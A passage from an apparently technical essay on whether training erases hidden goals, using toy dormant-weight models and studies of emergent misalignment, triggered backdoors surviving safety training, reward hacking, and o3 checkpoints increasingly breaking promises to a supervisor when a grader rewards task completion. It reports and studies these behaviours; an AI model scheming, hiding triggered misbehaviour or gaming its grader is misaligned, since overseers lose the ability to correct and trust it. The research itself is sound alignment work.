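The condition is hard to meet, because an agent that has to work out each time why it should behave well might sometimes make a mistake or run out of room to think. Each mistake would produce a gradient against the goal or against the reasoning that led from it. Nobody has measured how large these effects are in a real system, so the objection shows that a hidden goal could survive training, but not that one is likely to.

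Other commenters objected that training examples only determine how a network behaves on those examples, and that many behaviours the developers would not want also fit them. The experiments with repeated training runs support this, at least for behaviour, but they do not show that the alternatives that fit the examples include anything as elaborate as a plan.

In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Steven Byrnes objects that a person can keep a secret desire for years, and think millions of thoughts in the meantime, without the brain overwriting it. He guesses that this is because the brain edits desires mainly through temporal-difference learning, which adjusts a prediction of future reward whenever events turn out better or worse than expected. He considers this method much cruder than gradient descent. His objection therefore limits the scope of Pope and Belrose's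 essay, and he accepts that much of its optimism is plausible for AI trained like current language models. The human example is also hard to interpret, because it is unclear whether the brain's reward system pushes against such desires at all.

### A dormant weight

A network with two weights is enough to test the argument. It computes wx + cz, and the correct answer is x. In training z is always 0, so z can represent a situation that the training examples never include. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient on c is the average of

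(wx + cz − x) · z

which is zero on every example. Backpropagation gives c exact credit, and that credit is zero. If c starts at 0.5, it stays there while w moves to 1. On a new input with x = 1 and z = 1, the trained network answers 1.5 instead of 1.

Weight decay does shrink c. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay strength of 0.1, each step multiplies c by 0.99997, which leaves 74 per cent of it after 10,000 steps and 5 per cent after 100,000. But the rate of decay doesn't depend on what a weight does, so a dormant weight that made the network behave well on new inputs would shrink just as quickly.

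Pope and Belrose expect training to reuse such weights. To test this, let c carry the output of a hidden unit that also receives a useful input u:

wx + c(bu + vz)

The correct answer is now x + u, where x and u are independent and each has an average square of 1. The weights start at w = 1, b = 0, v = 1 and c = 0.5, so at first the unit responds only to z. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps c² − b² at its starting value of 0.25 and stops where cb = 1, with b ≈ 0.94 and c ≈ 1.06. The weight v never moves, because its gradient contains the factor z. Training has made the unit useful, as Pope and Belrose predict, but it has also more than doubled the network's response to z, from 0.5z to 1.06z.

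Reuse can also remove the response to z. Suppose the correct answer is x, as before, and b starts at 1. The unit's response to u is now an error, so training reduces cb to zero, ending with c = 0 and b at about 0.87. Because c = 0, the response to z disappears too. In both cases the gradient reaches c only through u, so what happens to the dormant behaviour depends on how the task uses u.

The argument works better when z does appear in training and raises the loss. If z equals 1 in one randomly chosen example out of 10,000 and the correct answer remains x, then c = 0.5 adds only 0.0000125 to the average loss. The table shows how much of c remains in the original two-weight network.

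| Training | After 10,000 steps | After 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| z never appears | 100% | 100% |
| z never appears, weight decay of 0.1 | 74% | 5% |
| z in 1 of 10,000 examples, plain gradient descent | 99.97% | 99.7% |
| z in 1 of 10,000 examples, Adam with batches of 64 | about 55% | about 0% |

Plain gradient descent would need about 23 million steps to halve c, because its steps are proportional to the gradient. Adam rescales each weight's steps, so even a rare and tiny loss produces steps of a useful size, and c reaches zero after just over 20,000 steps. Millidge expected better optimisers to close gaps of this kind, but no optimiser can do so in the first row, where there is no gradient to rescale.

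### How small an effect can each process detect?

Selection has little influence on a mutation whose effect on fitness is smaller than about 1/(2Ne), because the mutation takes over the population or dies out before such a small effect can make much difference. A neutral variant that takes over a population does so in about 4Ne generations on average, and most new variants die out much sooner.

A weight has no such deadline. Suppose its gradient averages g and varies between examples with a standard deviation of σ. Over T steps with B examples each, the average gradient moves the weight by ηgT, while random variation moves it by about ησ√(T/B). The average dominates once

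g > σ / √(BT)

With 64 examples per step and 100,000 steps, g can be 2,500 times smaller than σ and still determine which way the weight moves. Training for four times as long halves the smallest g that can do this. The formula assumes a constant slope and independent batches, which is only roughly true, but it shows how exact credit makes the nearly neutral band much narrower by letting a long enough run act on small, consistent effects.

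Exact credit does not move weights along strictly neutral directions, however. When z is always 0, the average gradient on c and its variation are both zero, so c stays the same throughout training. Without weight decay, a dormant circuit can therefore outlast an unused gene.

The credit is also exact only for tiny changes. Suppose a network with weights a and b computes abx, and the correct output is x. If both weights are 0, the gradient on each is zero, although setting both to 1 would give the correct output. Gradient descent can rebuild a circuit into something better only if the first steps toward it reduce the loss. So it won't necessarily dismantle a plan just because the plan's parts could do useful work elsewhere.

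### Misalignment that returns in the right context

Corrective training of language models gives a rough test of the dormant-weight model. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code. Earlier work had found that this also makes a model misbehave on unrelated topics, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice, an effect called emergent misalignment. The team then tried to repair the model by fine-tuning it on up to 10,000 ordinary chats with a helpful and harmless assistant.

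The researchers tested the result with eight open questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and collected 100 answers to each from three training runs. After 10,000 chats the model seemed repaired, giving almost no misaligned answers and scoring about the same on a test of truthfulness as before any of this training. But when the researchers told it to write its answers as Python strings, which resembled the insecure-code examples, 0.41 per cent of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without that instruction, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

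If the rate applies to all 2,400 answers, it amounts to about ten, mainly from two of the eight questions. In a related experiment with the same coding instruction, a model trained on a mixture that was 90 per cent insecure code gave misaligned answers 25 per cent of the time. Corrective training therefore seems to have removed most of the misbehaviour even in the coding context. Training would not have moved a strictly dormant weight, so the chats must have changed weights that the model also uses when it writes in a code format, which partly supports Pope and Belrose.

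The trigger's effect may nevertheless have survived. In the original work on emergent misalignment, prompts that resembled code raised GPT-4o's share of misaligned answers from 20 to 65 per cent, multiplying the odds by about seven. After corrective training, the coding instruction still multiplied the odds by about ten. We would expect this if the chats reduced a general tendency to misbehave but not the part that depends on context. Dubiński and colleagues propose a similar split between conditional and unconditional effects. But the two figures come from different prompts, and the second is based on a handful of answers.

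Mixing the two kinds of data from the start gave a much clearer result. When a fifth of the examples were insecure code and the rest were ordinary chats, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time, and 22.3 per cent of the time with the coding instruction. The training loss favoured insecure code in one context and good behaviour in the other, and the model learned both, so in this respect its internals followed the objective closely. But the bad behaviour also spread from insecure code to every topic the model discussed in that format, which none of the training examples had required.

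Dubiński and colleagues also cite evidence that conditional behaviour can be harder to remove. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave safety training on chat-like prompts to models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. Misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70 per cent of it remained on tasks where the model acted as an agent. Evan Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained models to misbehave when given a trigger, and under some conditions the behaviour survived further supervised, reinforcement and adversarial training. These results fit the dormant-weight model better than the 0.41 per cent result does. They suggest that whether the behaviour survives depends on how much the trigger's circuitry overlaps with the circuitry the corrective examples use.

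### One score for a whole answer

Developers also train language models with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Backpropagation still computes exactly how each weight affects the probability of an answer. But the grader usually scores the answer as a whole, so every feature of a high-scoring answer becomes more common, whether or not it raised the score. Natural selection likewise acts on whole organisms, so genetic variants that didn't help can spread along with those that did.

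Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe the effect with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let s be the amount of some trait in an answer, T the average amount across all answers, and ω the ratio of an answer's probability after an update to its probability before. Then

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω · Δs]

where E is the average over answers before the update. The second term covers changes in the trait score of a given answer, and it is zero for anything that can be read from the text. Suppose half the answers flatter the user, and an update makes those 20 per cent more likely and the others 20 per cent less likely. The covariance is 0.1, and flattery rises from 50 to 60 per cent.

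One test of this used a small model with half a billion weights that learned to solve multiple-choice arithmetic problems. Prompts included a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct, so agreeing with a suggestion earned reward whenever the suggestion was right. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. When they were right 10 or 25 per cent of the time, or when there were no suggestions, it had almost no tendency to do so.

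The team also tracked 15 features inside a model with two billion weights as it trained on school mathematics problems. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features. Features that initially correlated with correct answers generally became more active, those that correlated with wrong answers became less active, and those with almost no correlation stayed near their starting levels. This is some evidence that internals track reward and that features uncorrelated with reward are close to neutral. The evidence is limited because the researchers froze the layers that produced the features, so training could change how often the model wrote answers that activated a feature, but not the feature itself.

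The Price equation is true by definition, so its 0.98 correlation with the data mainly shows that the measurements were accurate. Soubki and colleagues describe it as a way to account for changes between checkpoints and do not use it to forecast a whole training run.

Forecasts need extra assumptions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts how behaviours change from how common they are before reinforcement learning and how much advantage they have under the reward. If the trait in question is the reward R itself, the same reasoning gives

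dR/dt = κησ_R

where σ_R is the standard deviation of the rewards within a group of answers to the same prompt, η is the learning rate and κ is a constant fitted on one run. Reward rises fastest when answers differ most, and stops rising when they all score the same. Across 318 runs, predictions from this equation had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. The developers used such predictions to suppress habits such as unnecessary formatting.

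An answer that the model never gives cannot earn a reward. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes games in which a familiar key usually works but a hammer is sometimes the better choice. Reinforcement learning mostly improved the models' decisions, closing 74 to 95 per cent of the gap in reward between the original models and the best possible strategy. But where switching to the hammer was rare, training cut its already small probability by a quarter to a half. The probabilities of all the actions must add up to one, so each reward for using the key made the hammer less likely. An untried action can therefore become rarer during training, unlike a dormant weight, which keeps its value if training never tests it.

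### Do trained networks pursue their reward?

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, separates reward-hacking, where a model earns reward through actions its designers did not intend, from reward-seeking, where it reasons about what would earn reward and acts accordingly. His example of reward-hacking without reward-seeking is a simulated boat that spins to collect reward but has no concept of reward. Conversely, a model is reward-seeking but not reward-hacking if it decides not to cheat on a programming test only because it expects a grader to catch it.

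Training often does not select between a model that tries to please the grader and one that tries to do what the developers want. If the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, both models give the same answers and earn the same reward. The gradient then favours neither, just as it favours no value of c when z is always 0.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate the two. The team took four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training, and made two copies of each. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents saying, for example, that the grader prefers single quotation marks in code while users prefer double ones. They fine-tuned the other on documents saying the reverse. The difference between the copies' behavior shows whose preference the model follows.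 The method uses opposite beliefs because a model taught only what the grader likes may infer that users like it too.

Across 14 coding tests, the later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Their choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less. In one honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could then finish its work only by breaking the promise.

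| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing the task | When the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In log-odds, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. This is good evidence that beliefs about the grader influenced the model's behaviour more as training went on. It also counts against any claim that reinforcement learning leaves such dispositions to chance. But only two of the four main coding tests showed a clear rise, and the evidence from the other two was mixed. Højmark and colleagues checked other explanations, such as later checkpoints being better at learning from the documents, and found that none accounted for the change.

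The trend may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the study by comparing versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. One failed replication on a different model does not refute the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning does not always produce reward-seeking.

Both studies infer what a model is pursuing from its behaviour. Anthropic has more direct evidence about internals, which Højmark and colleagues summarise. Researchers could tell from Claude Fable 5's internal activity whether a training environment was easy to cheat in, and this distinction grew sharper during training. When they suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. At least part of the network had therefore come to represent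 the process that scored it, and used that representation to score well.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. A simpler toy model, in *Physics of RL*, shows why the result might depend on the training tasks. Let p be the share of answers in which the model reasons about reward, R₁ the average reward of those answers, and R₂ the average reward of the rest. Leaving out a constant for the speed of learning, p changes roughly as

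dp/dt = p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₂)

which is also a standard equation for how selection changes the frequency of a variant. Reasoning about reward can help in many environments, while a habit suited to one environment may be useless in the next. The model therefore predicts that more varied training favours reward-seeking, provided that the skill transfers well between environments. Its assumptions are crude by its own account. For instance, it sorts every answer into one of two kinds, and getting better at one kind does not help with the other.

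Training can eventually bring both kinds of answer to full reward. R₁ then equals R₂, and the share of answers that include reasoning about reward stays at whatever level it has reached.
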